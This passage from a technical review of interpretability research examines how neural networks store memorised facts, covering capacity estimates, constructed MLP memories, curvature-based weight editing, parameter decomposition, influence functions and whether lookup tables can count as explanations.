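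*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made the same kind of measurement on random labels and found only about 0.8 bits. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so that relationship seems robust. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on what the model stores and how researchers train it.

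### Directions for single examples

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise details of their training data until they run out of capacity, and then rely more on general patterns. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues had already studied how a similar change affects the inside of a very small network.

Their network compresses an input x with 10,000 features into two dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

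h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was absent from 99.9% of inputs, so an input had about ten features and two inputs rarely shared any. Henighan and colleagues used fixed training sets of different sizes, whereas Elhage and colleagues had given similar networks unlimited data in earlier work on superposition.

With few training examples, their vectors h formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the directions for the 10,000 features had no clear pattern. The network had memorised its data by giving each example its own direction, and a negative constant added before the ReLU could remove most of the interference between them. With thousands of examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest.

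The researchers tracked this change by measuring how much of a dimension each example has to itself:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length 1. For a polygon with T corners, D_i is 2/T, so the examples share the two dimensions equally. An analogous measure for features was small when the dataset was small, but it was large for five features once the network generalised.

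Between these regimes, more data made the network worse on new inputs before making it better, a pattern called double descent. Two outside researchers replicated the main results. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that the network learned general features once the data contained each feature about ten times. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, that example got its own corner of the pentagon, alongside four general features. This suggests how a network could have a feature for one very frequent item while treating the rest more generally.

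Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) attributes much of the confusing behaviour between the two regimes to poor optimisation. With better-chosen learning rates, the memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when the best solution switched abruptly to the general one. Before then, the memorising solution changed gradually, and above about 1,000 examples it increasingly memorised clusters of examples with shared features instead of single examples. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

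These networks show that memorisation can be described cleanly in terms of directions, as long as we count microfeatures as features. A search for only general features would have found no clear structure. But the networks had to reproduce their inputs, whereas recalling a fact means producing something the input does not contain.

### Building an MLP from a list of facts

If we understood how an MLP stores facts, we should be able to write down weights for any list of facts without training. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, do this for gated MLPs, the type in most newer models. ("Hebbian memory" is another name for the linear associative memory above.) Their basic construction is

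MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A and G are random, and B follows from the facts:

B = Σ_i v_i (A k_i ⊙ G k_i)ᵀ

Here k_i is the key of fact i and v_i is its value. The layer behaves approximately like a memory that squares the dot products between keys. Squaring would not have corrected the results for athletes B and D in two dimensions. But in 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product between random keys is about 0.03, and squaring reduces it to about 0.001.

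Garcia and colleagues study the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one. For F facts with random keys and values, they prove that the smallest margin is at least about

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

for some constant C. The 1 comes from the fact itself and the other term from interference. The margin is positive if md, which is proportional to the number of parameters, exceeds a constant times F log F. Apart from that constant, no method could do better, because picking one of F answers takes log₂ F bits for each fact. A barely positive margin is not enough inside a transformer, though, since attention passes the MLP a noisy version of the key.

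Their most efficient version chooses A and G by least squares instead of at random. It needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than Nichani's construction for the same number of facts, but 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Inside a one-layer transformer, it needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP.

In the random version, an MLP can come within a constant factor of the best possible capacity even though its neurons read arbitrary directions, so high capacity is not evidence that neurons are meaningful. Trained MLPs store facts more efficiently than the constructed ones, but nobody has shown whether the way they do so involves recognisable features.

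The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a theorem that sounds as if it would answer this question. It rewrites the output of any such MLP as a sum over stored examples x_i:

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ_i MLP(x_i) K(x_i, z)

K measures how similar the hidden neurons' activity is for z and x_i, after correcting for correlations between neurons. The equation follows from matrix algebra, so it holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs x_i, including inputs that the MLP never saw in training. Like the key-value description of MLPs, it is a way to write down the computation, but it cannot show whether the network has memorised those particular examples.

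### Facts in the embeddings

In all of these memories except Henighan's, subjects have fixed, usually random vectors, and the weights store the facts. But a language model also learns its embeddings. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead to a very different solution, in which a subject's vector already contains the answers.

They consider N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects with N attributes at random, so no fact helps to predict another. Each attribute gets a code, which is a list of +1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding is simply the codes of its R attributes placed side by side. For example, give basketball the code (1, 1, −1) and Chicago the code (−1, 1, 1), and let relation 1 be a player's sport and relation 2 his team's city. Treating Michael Jordan as a single token, his embedding is

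(1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0)

The last entry is reserved for the relation. Attention adds the embedding of "plays the sport of", which is zero except for a 1 in that entry. The MLP then has to keep the first block and delete the second. If the prompt asks for relation j, the MLP computes a penalty 2|ℓ − j| for each block ℓ and turns every entry c of that block into

ReLU(c − penalty) − ReLU(−c − penalty)

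For the sport block, the penalty is 0 and the result is c. For the city block, the penalty is 2, so both ReLUs receive negative numbers and the result is 0. Adding the blocks gives (1, 1, −1), the code for basketball. This MLP only selects a block and contains nothing about Michael Jordan or any other athlete, so it would work equally well for people it had never processed.

The codes can be short because the number of possible codes doubles with every extra entry, so log₂ N entries are enough to give N attributes different codes. The codes must also be far enough apart for the network to read an answer reliably, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that 6 log₂ N entries are enough. If we draw codes of this length at random, the chance that a given pair overlaps too much is at most 2N^(−2.4). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is below N^(−0.4),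 which is less than 1. A suitable set of codes must therefore exist.

With 4,096 attributes, log₂ N is 12 and each code has 72 entries. A code's dot product with itself is 72, and with any other code it is at most 54, so the correct attribute always scores highest. Subject embeddings need 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, and the number of neurons in the MLP also grows only as R log N.

The whole network still needs more than a logarithmic number of parameters, because the information is stored in the embedding table instead of the MLP's weights. The table has one row for each of the N subjects, and each row has about R log N numbers. Its size therefore grows as NR log N, roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total parameter count is similar to that of other constructions.

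### What trained networks do

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models learned every fact with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,153 in the construction. Each subject has 16 answers, each with 4,096 possibilities, for a total of 192 bits, so the trained embeddings must be quite densely packed if they hold most of that information. When they froze the subject embeddings at random values, the models needed at least 512 dimensions.

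They also varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. The smallest sufficient dimension grew with log₂ N, which rises only from 7 to 15 over this range. With frozen embeddings, the dimension grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP had a fixed width, and to √N when the width grew with the dimension. We would expect both frozen-embedding results if the number of weights outside the embeddings has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

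Several experiments suggest that the trained models use a mechanism like the constructed one. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects predicted the right attributes from the embeddings of other subjects almost perfectly. With frozen embeddings, the map did no better than chance. Changing one attribute along the direction given by this map changed the model's answer for that relation and left its answers for other relations mostly unchanged.

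The most convincing test replaced all the facts at once. The researchers froze the trained network, invented new random facts, and used the linear maps to calculate embeddings to encode them. The model then answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which an MLP that stored the old facts as keys and values could not have done. The same test on a model trained with frozen embeddings gave accuracy near chance.

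The models' mistakes fit this explanation too. With only 48 dimensions, a model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its wrong answers were true of the right subject but for a different relation, like answering "Chicago" when asked for Jordan's sport. Random errors would be of this kind 0.37% of the time. In a frozen-embedding model with similar accuracy, the share was 39%. Real language models may make this mistake less often, because in this experiment every attribute could be the answer to every relation, whereas a city and a sport are rarely both plausible ways to complete the same sentence.

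Random facts can therefore lead to orderly storage. One subject's attributes don't predict another's, but all subjects share the same relations and the same set of possible attributes, so the network can use one direction for an attribute wherever it occurs and one selection procedure for all subjects. The attribute claim is true of these networks, and the MLP's job is simple to describe. But the list of which attributes belong to which subject has no simple description, so the network has to store it entry by entry.

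This arrangement works less well for questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer them in one pass, the model would need each subject's vector to hold the answers to every possible chain. With 16 relations and two steps, that is 256 answers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this requires much larger embeddings or many more weights, unless the model writes out the intermediate answer. It can then look up the wife's embedding and use it to find her mother.

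### From one token to a whole name

These results are hard to apply to language models mainly because a name usually has several tokens, and the embedding of "Jordan" alone cannot hold Michael Jordan's attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for such names the sum of attributes may form in a middle layer.

They found some support for this in five language models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the answer's unembedding vector from the vector at the end of the subject's name. Each probe's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the right answer, so a perfect probe would score 1. For facts about people, the score averaged 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Only the improvement over the embeddings is evidence of retrieval, and that evidence is correlational, unlike the results for the small networks.

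Another experiment shows that tokenisation affects how well a probe can recover facts from embeddings. A one-layer model with about 7.3 million parameters was trained on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with a separate token for every word. It memorised 99.4% of the facts checked. A probe applied to the average embedding of the words in a name found the right answer 71% of the time, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment where each name was a single token.

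In a model such as Pythia, the vector at the end of "Michael Jordan" would have to take the place of the embedding row. Geometric recall could then explain how that vector encodes both basketball and Chicago, and how later layers select one of them. But the embedding table has no row for Michael Jordan, so the early layers have to compute the vector from "Michael" and "Jordan", and their weights must store which attributes belong to that combination. The fixed-key memories of Nichani and Garcia may still be the better model for this step.

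## Can memorised content be told apart from general computation in the weights?

The small networks in the previous section stored only the facts that researchers gave them. In a language model, the weight matrices that store facts also hold grammar, reasoning and everything else the model has learned. If memorised content uses the weights in a measurably different way, researchers could separate it from the rest without working out what any neuron means.

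### Curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, attempted this using the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. In a trained model, moving the weights by a small amount δ changes the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small step that way raises it a lot.

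Merullo and colleagues argue that memorised content should be found where the curvature of the loss, averaged over a whole dataset, is low. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is often sharply curved, because slight changes to the weights make the model forget it. Averaging over many other examples can make this curvature small. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 examples. One direction in its weights supports a general skill and has a curvature of 1 on every example. Another supports a single memorised example, with a curvature of 50 on that example and 0 on the other 999. The average curvature is 1 for the general direction and 0.05 for the memorised one.

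The full Hessian is too large to compute, since a matrix with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only two averages for each weight matrix W. If a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, these are

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

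An eigenvector v_j of A has a large eigenvalue μ_j if inputs tend to be large in that direction. An eigenvector u_i of G has a large eigenvalue λ_i if the loss is sensitive to outputs in that direction. Together they define a component u_i v_jᵀ, which reads along v_j and writes along u_i. Its approximate curvature is λ_i μ_j, and the whole matrix is a sum of such components:

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

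To edit the matrix, the researchers rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set every other C_ij to zero. For example, if the two values of λ are 9 and 1 and the two values of μ are 4 and 1, the components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. If the chosen share is 60%, the first component is enough, so the edit deletes the other three.

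Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They used examples of memorised text to choose the layers, though ranking the components does not require such examples.

### What the edit removes

In one test of verbatim recitation, the model received 64 tokens of a training passage and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. In another, it had to produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes. Closed-book questions require the model to answer from its weights, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

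| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Closed-book questions (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Closed-book questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Open-book version of TriviaQA | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% |
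| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8. General damage does not explain the pattern, because a comparison method that trains on specific passages to suppress them raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model still scored 76.6% on TriviaQA and 61.0% on GSM8K.

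Curvature may not be the best way to choose which components to delete. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting those with the smallest singular values, which requires no data. This reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotes, almost the same as the curvature method. In a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotes (27.7% against 39.6%). They do not report how the singular-value edit affected facts or arithmetic.

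The best evidence that the edit targets memorisation comes from an image classifier. It was trained with random labels on 10% of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of these images. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

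In the language model, recitation seems much more fragile than factual recall, but the recitation test requires more correct tokens. Suppose the edit left an 80% chance of getting each memorised token right, independently of the others. The model would complete an eight-token quote 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time, while still recalling 80% of one-token facts. Both figures are close to the measured results. Real errors aren't independent, but facts and quotes may depend on low-curvature weights to a similar degree.

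The method also affects some facts much more than others. On 26 of the relations from Hernandez's dataset, accuracy barely changed for common associations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. We would expect this if curvature measures how often the model uses a weight, because a fact that helps to predict thousands of passages contributes to the average curvature just as a general skill does. The method might therefore keep the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball but delete an obscure player's sport, although the model has memorised both. It could also delete a general procedure that the model rarely needs.

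The results also don't show where the model stores facts. In the standard account of recall, the model retrieves attributes at the end of the name in early and middle layers, so editing layers 23 to 25 may damage the later steps that turn a retrieved attribute into an answer rather than the stored facts.

### If arithmetic behaves like recall

The edited model sometimes reasoned correctly but miscalculated. On a word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that it may calculate precisely using weights it needs for little else, and low curvature is compatible with both explanations.

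The model could store an addition table for small numbers. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and specifying each sum takes about 7.5 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the table would fit in about 30,000 parameters. A table for five-digit numbers would need about 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model has, so correct answers to unfamiliar large sums would be evidence that the model uses a procedure to add.

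A model could also combine memorisation and general computation when it does arithmetic, for example by recalling the sums of single digits and using a general procedure to carry. Damaging the memorised sums would then ruin its answers even if the procedure were intact. Arithmetic would therefore not be a clean contrast to memorised facts, because it would depend partly on recall.

### Splitting the weights into parts

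K-FAC's components come from a fixed formula, so there is no particular reason for any of them to match a mechanism in the model. Parameter decomposition learns the components instead. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Part c reads along the direction V_c and writes along the direction U_c. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The aim is for the model to need only a few parts on any given input. The parts add up to the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder replaces an MLP with a different network.

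For each input x, a small network estimates how important each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this g_c(x). The method then multiplies the part by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts
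- the difference between the original model's output and its output when all the matrices use randomly reduced parts
- the same difference when only one matrix at a time uses them
- Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p, summed over all the matrices, which penalises the method for calling parts important

The random reductions keep the method from missing parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part raises the score of "basketball" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that always removed them together could label both unimportant. Reducing them by different amounts changes the score, which shows that the model uses them.

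In small artificial networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms. It would also find something in the messy network from the first section. If r_i is the direction in that network's hidden layer that picks out athlete i alone, and s_i is the direction for the athlete's sport, the output matrix treats all 1,000 athletes exactly as this sum would:

Σ_i s_i r_iᵀ

Removing Jordan's term would erase his sport and leave everyone else's unchanged. But all the basketball players' terms write in the same direction, so they also add up to a single part for basketball. Under both descriptions, the matrix needs only one part for any given athlete, so the four losses do not favour either. A part for one fact would show which weights store that fact, but the direction the part reads could still be an arbitrary solution to the equations.

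### Parts of a real language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They added a penalty that favours splitting a frequently used part into several less frequently used ones. They also added a search for the most damaging ways to reduce supposedly unimportant parts, which random reductions could miss. The result had about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

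The parts are often easy to interpret. Some respond to opening brackets or forms of the verb "to be". The researchers also made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing one part's output. Quadrupling the number of available parts hardly changed how many the method used, whereas larger transcoders kept using more latents.

However, the case studies cover attention patterns, pronouns, brackets and emoticons, and none identifies a part for a particular fact about the world, such as an athlete's sport. The closest case is the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost". One part that helps represent that a princess is female also responds to various female names and to some unrelated scientific text, so it looks more like part of the attribute "female" than a separate entry for "princess".

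This example also shows that a simple circuit can be misleading. A circuit with six parts predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to restore some of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this test much better had 150 parts. An account of factual recall based on a few parts could fail in the same way.

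Parts for individual facts might be missing for several reasons. A model this small may know few facts. The researchers did not decompose the embedding table, which can store facts, as it did in Ravfogel's small networks. They also counted a part as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million, which would exclude a part needed just for an athlete whose name appears once in 100 million tokens.

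The decomposition is also imperfect. When the importance values alone determined how much of each part was kept, the resulting model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 9.4% of its training. A long enough search could also find ways to change the model's output drastically by reducing only the supposedly unimportant parts.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, did find parts linked to particular facts, but under much narrower conditions. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP layer, they found two parts specific to the Bryant sentence, at the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one specific to the Woods sentence, at "Woods". Suppressing one player's parts in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for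 that player but had little effect on the prediction for the other. In a check on 100 other facts, the damage also appeared limited.

A part needed for only one of the two sentences could represent Bryant's sport, Bryant himself or basketball in general. Prompts about his team and about other basketball players would help to tell these apart. A decomposition of only two sentences can also introduce a shortcut that the original model does not use. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training. The names they used are also easier to link to a sport than Michael Jordan's, because "Kobe" alone strongly suggests basketball.

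They also found that GPT-2 could still recall Bryant's sport after they zeroed the whole MLP layer where editing the fact worked best. They call this conclusive evidence that the fact is not stored there, but that layer could still be one of several that supply the fact.

### Does memorisation have its own layers?

Studies differ on where networks memorise. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (Dankers and Titov, 2024) reviews earlier work and describes a common view from image classification that early layers learn general features and late layers memorise. One later study found small groups of memorising neurons throughout the network. For facts in language models, different studies point to early, middle or final layers. For verbatim recitation, a study of GPT-Neo-125M pointed mainly to early layers, whereas Merullo's edit of the much larger OLMo-2 worked best in late layers.

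Dankers and Titov tested this in a more controlled way. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, with random wrong labels on 15% of the training examples. In one test, they replaced layers of a model with layers from a copy trained on the correct labels, and checked whether the model forgot the wrong ones.

No single layer held the memorised labels. On two of the tasks, sentiment and textual entailment, replacing any one layer undid at most about a fifth as much memorisation as replacing all 12 layers. The layers gradually moved a mislabelled example towards its assigned label. Where most of this happened depended on the task, and deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the model generalised well to new data. The four methods for locating memorisation did not always agree, so earlier studies may conflict partly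 because they used different methods.

Learning a wrong label during fine-tuning may differ from learning a fact during pretraining. The model already represents the review and only has to change the label it assigns, but it also has to combine the parts of Michael Jordan's name to learn his sport. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a universal memorisation layer than about where language models store facts.

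### Tracing a fact to its training documents

Influence functions answer a different question, which is what training text a recalled fact came from. They estimate how the model's answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. If L(q) is the loss on the correct answer to a question q, and L(z) is the loss on a document z, the estimated influence is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

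∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is again the Hessian, so researchers can use approximations related to K-FAC here too. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

Dividing by curvature gives rarely used directions more influence on the score. In the earlier case with 1,000 training examples, suppose a question and a document both have a gradient of 1 along the same direction. That direction adds 1 to the influence score if it is the general one, with a curvature of 1, but 20 if it is the memorised one, with a curvature of 0.05. A document about an obscure athlete can therefore have a high influence score for a question about him even though it had little effect on the model overall.

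*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied influence functions to two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of the same kind, and these documents usually contained neither the final answer nor the intermediate results. This is some evidence that the models did not solve the problems from a memorised table, though the sample may have missed relevant documents.

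Influence scores can miss the source of a well-known fact. If thousands of documents mention that Michael Jordan played basketball, giving one of them slightly more weight in training barely changes the model's answer. Even a correct ranking of documents would not explain how the model computes that answer.

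## When is a lookup table the right description of what a network does?

After failing to explain how Pythia matches athletes to sports, the Google DeepMind team argued in the fourth post of *Fact Finding* that when a task is pure memorisation, no circuit explanation can do better than writing out the whole table of names and sports. In the same post, they suggested using influence functions because these can show why a model learned a fact even if nobody knows how the model recalls it.

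### The argument

The team distinguish microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes one example or a small cluster of closely related ones. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", describes many examples, and could help a network generalise if it is relevant to the task.

Two sets of red and blue points illustrate the difference between applying a rule and looking up memorised answers. In one set, the colours form a checkerboard, so a network can work out which square a point is in and answer with that square's colour. In the other, the colours are random, so a point's neighbours give no information about its colour and the network has to memorise the colour of every point.

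The argument has four steps:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature that is available before the lookup helps to predict the answer. If one did, old examples would help with new ones.
2. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple operations whose intermediate results mean something relevant to the problem.
3. The network has no need to represent macrofeatures that do not help to predict the answer, and any that it does represent will not explain how it gets the answer.
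4. The intermediate results are therefore just combinations of microfeatures, and the only circuit explanation left is the table itself.

The opening step is true by definition, but only because it includes the words "available before the lookup". The macrofeature "plays basketball" predicts an athlete's sport perfectly, but it is also the answer. The team exclude it, along with anything the network could derive from it, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8 inches". The argument therefore targets the lookup claim and is compatible with the attribute claim.

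The team found macrofeatures in Pythia that are irrelevant to an athlete's sport. For example, "first name is George" remains present through all five layers of the circuit because the residual stream carries the original name vectors along. This does not explain how the model looks up the sport of any particular George.

### Every network is a sum of lookup tables

The phrase "combinations of microfeatures" has an exact meaning here. Consider a hypothetical neuron that has an activity of 3 for LeBron James, a basketball player, and 1 for Aaron Judge, a baseball player. On a fixed list of athletes, we can write its activity as

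3·is_LeBron_James + 1·is_Aaron_Judge + …

with one term for each athlete. This is a lookup table. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activities, so it is a lookup table too, and so is the output of the whole network. Training has to find tables that add up to a high score for the right sport and a low score for the others.

The table below shows how this could work with three neurons and made-up numbers. The score for basketball is A + B − C.

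| Athlete | Sport | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | basketball | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Aaron Judge | baseball | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Babe Ruth | baseball | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

No single neuron separates the two sports, because none has a cutoff that puts both basketball players on one side and both baseball players on the other. The combined score classifies all four players correctly.

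We can describe any network as a lookup table if we restrict it to a finite set of inputs, whether or not it has memorised anything. The team's example is a network that classifies the 70,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images. We can write each of its neurons as a table with 70,000 entries, one per image, even if the network works just as well on new images. But if a neuron detects vertical edges on the left side of an image, that description is far more useful than the table.

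Being able to describe a network perfectly with a table is not evidence that the network memorised anything. A table is the right description only if there is no better one, and it is practical only for small sets of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is why Nanda and colleagues say that treating a whole language model as a lookup table is possible but unproductive. A table is more practical for the names of known athletes, which are a much smaller set.

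### Useful steps that do not predict the answer

The weakest premise is that a network does not need macrofeatures that do not predict the answer. Suppose a network found athletes by an alphabetical search, starting with whether the surname comes before M. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of 1,000 athletes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. None of these questions would help predict the athlete's sport, but each would be an intelligible step towards identifying the athlete.

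Real models can also look up facts in intelligible steps. To identify Michael Jordan, Pythia has to detect that the first name is Michael, even though that name alone is almost no help in predicting his sport. An entity cell like those in Qwen2.5 would also be a meaningful step towards the answer. Whether a lookup has intelligible steps therefore depends on how the network organises it, and we can't work that out from the definition of pure memorisation.

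This objection applies only to how the network finds an athlete's entry. The alphabetical search would explain that step, but the sport is still an arbitrary entry that the network has to store, and there would be nothing further to understand about why that entry is "basketball".

The organisation might also be recognisable even if no individual neuron means anything. The Google DeepMind team's example is bagging, which combines the votes of many weak classifiers whose errors are uncorrelated. If 1,001 neurons were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Finding that a layer works this way would be a real discovery. But the team see no efficient way to search for such hypotheses, because each one they rule out has close variants that are harder to test. They also doubt that an explanation without meaningful intermediate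 states would be very useful.

Some memorising networks, such as the small ones that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, have a recognisable organisation. For verbatim recitation, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs* (2025) identifies circuits containing at most 5% of the connections between a model's components. The circuits that can start a recitation can also keep it going, but some circuits can only keep it going. These findings describe how a model switches into recitation, but not how it stores the passage.

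### Facts that predict other facts

Facts can also be partly predictable from each other, even if the names reveal nothing. In another of the Google DeepMind team's examples, each point has a random colour and a shape, but nearly all blue points are circles and nearly all red points are crosses. A network can store a point's colour and shape together more efficiently than separately.

Suppose there are 1,000 athletes and 90 teams, with 30 teams in each of three sports. Specifying an athlete's team takes log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5 bits, and specifying a sport takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Storing every athlete's sport separately would take about 1,585 bits. Storing each team's sport instead would take about 143 bits, and the network could then infer an athlete's sport from their team.

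If a network represents "plays for the Chicago Bulls" before it retrieves an athlete's sport, that macrofeature predicts the sport. The network still has to memorise who plays for the Bulls, so the argument about pure memorisation applies to looking up the team instead. Judging whether a task is pure memorisation therefore requires considering everything the network knows about the athletes, not just one relation.

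### Rules of thumb

Many tasks that require memorisation also have rules that usually work. For example, adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but a model has to memorise that the plural of "child" is "children". The Google DeepMind team call this memorisation with rules of thumb. A network that does such a task may well have interpretable macrofeatures for the rule, but it still needs a lookup for the exceptions.

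An athlete's name may be a weak hint to their sport, since it can suggest a cultural background that is more common in some sports than others. The team ignored such hints because Pythia did much better at identifying the sport than they thought the hints alone would allow.

We can measure how much a rule of thumb helps by counting the bits that it saves. The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. Suppose a network has to store 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes". If there is no pattern, this takes 1,000 bits. If a rule gives the right label for a share q of the cases, we can store the rule and a list of its exceptions. The list takes about

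1,000 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

bits. For rules of different accuracy, this gives:

| Labels the rule gets right | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 60% | 971 | 29 |
| 90% | 469 | 531 |
| 99% | 81 | 919 |

The rule shortens the description only if we can state it in fewer bits than it saves. A rule that is right 90% of the time can take up to 531 bits, but one that is right 60% of the time has to fit into 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. With a million labels, the 60% rule would save about 29,000 bits, so it could be worth storing even if it were quite complicated.

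The rule that is right for 90% of the labels still leaves 469 bits of exceptions to memorise, almost half of the original information. A researcher who found such a rule in a network would therefore have explained most of its answers but only about half of what it had to store.

If we judge descriptions by their length, nobody can be certain that a table is the best one. The binary digits of π look random, but a short program generates them. The length of the shortest description of some data is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and as Morris and colleagues note, there is no general way to compute it. We can show that a table is not the best description by finding a shorter one, but failing to find one does little to show that the table is the best.

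For this reason, it helps to study networks trained on labels assigned at random. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained toy networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They report that these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, and they left the experiments out of the series because all the results were negative. Hidden patterns in the data might explain the failure for athletes, but they cannot explain it for random labels. The toy networks could still have been organised in a way that the team did not recognise.

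### A network that memorises first and computes later

Even when a short rule fits the data, a network may not use it. In addition modulo 113, for example, sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a network could learn the task either as a table or as a calculation.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the other 70%. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". A lookup table of the training pairs could not reach that accuracy on the unseen pairs, because it would have no entries for them.

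By the end of training, the network turned numbers into angles. It represented a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and did the same for b. It then combined them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

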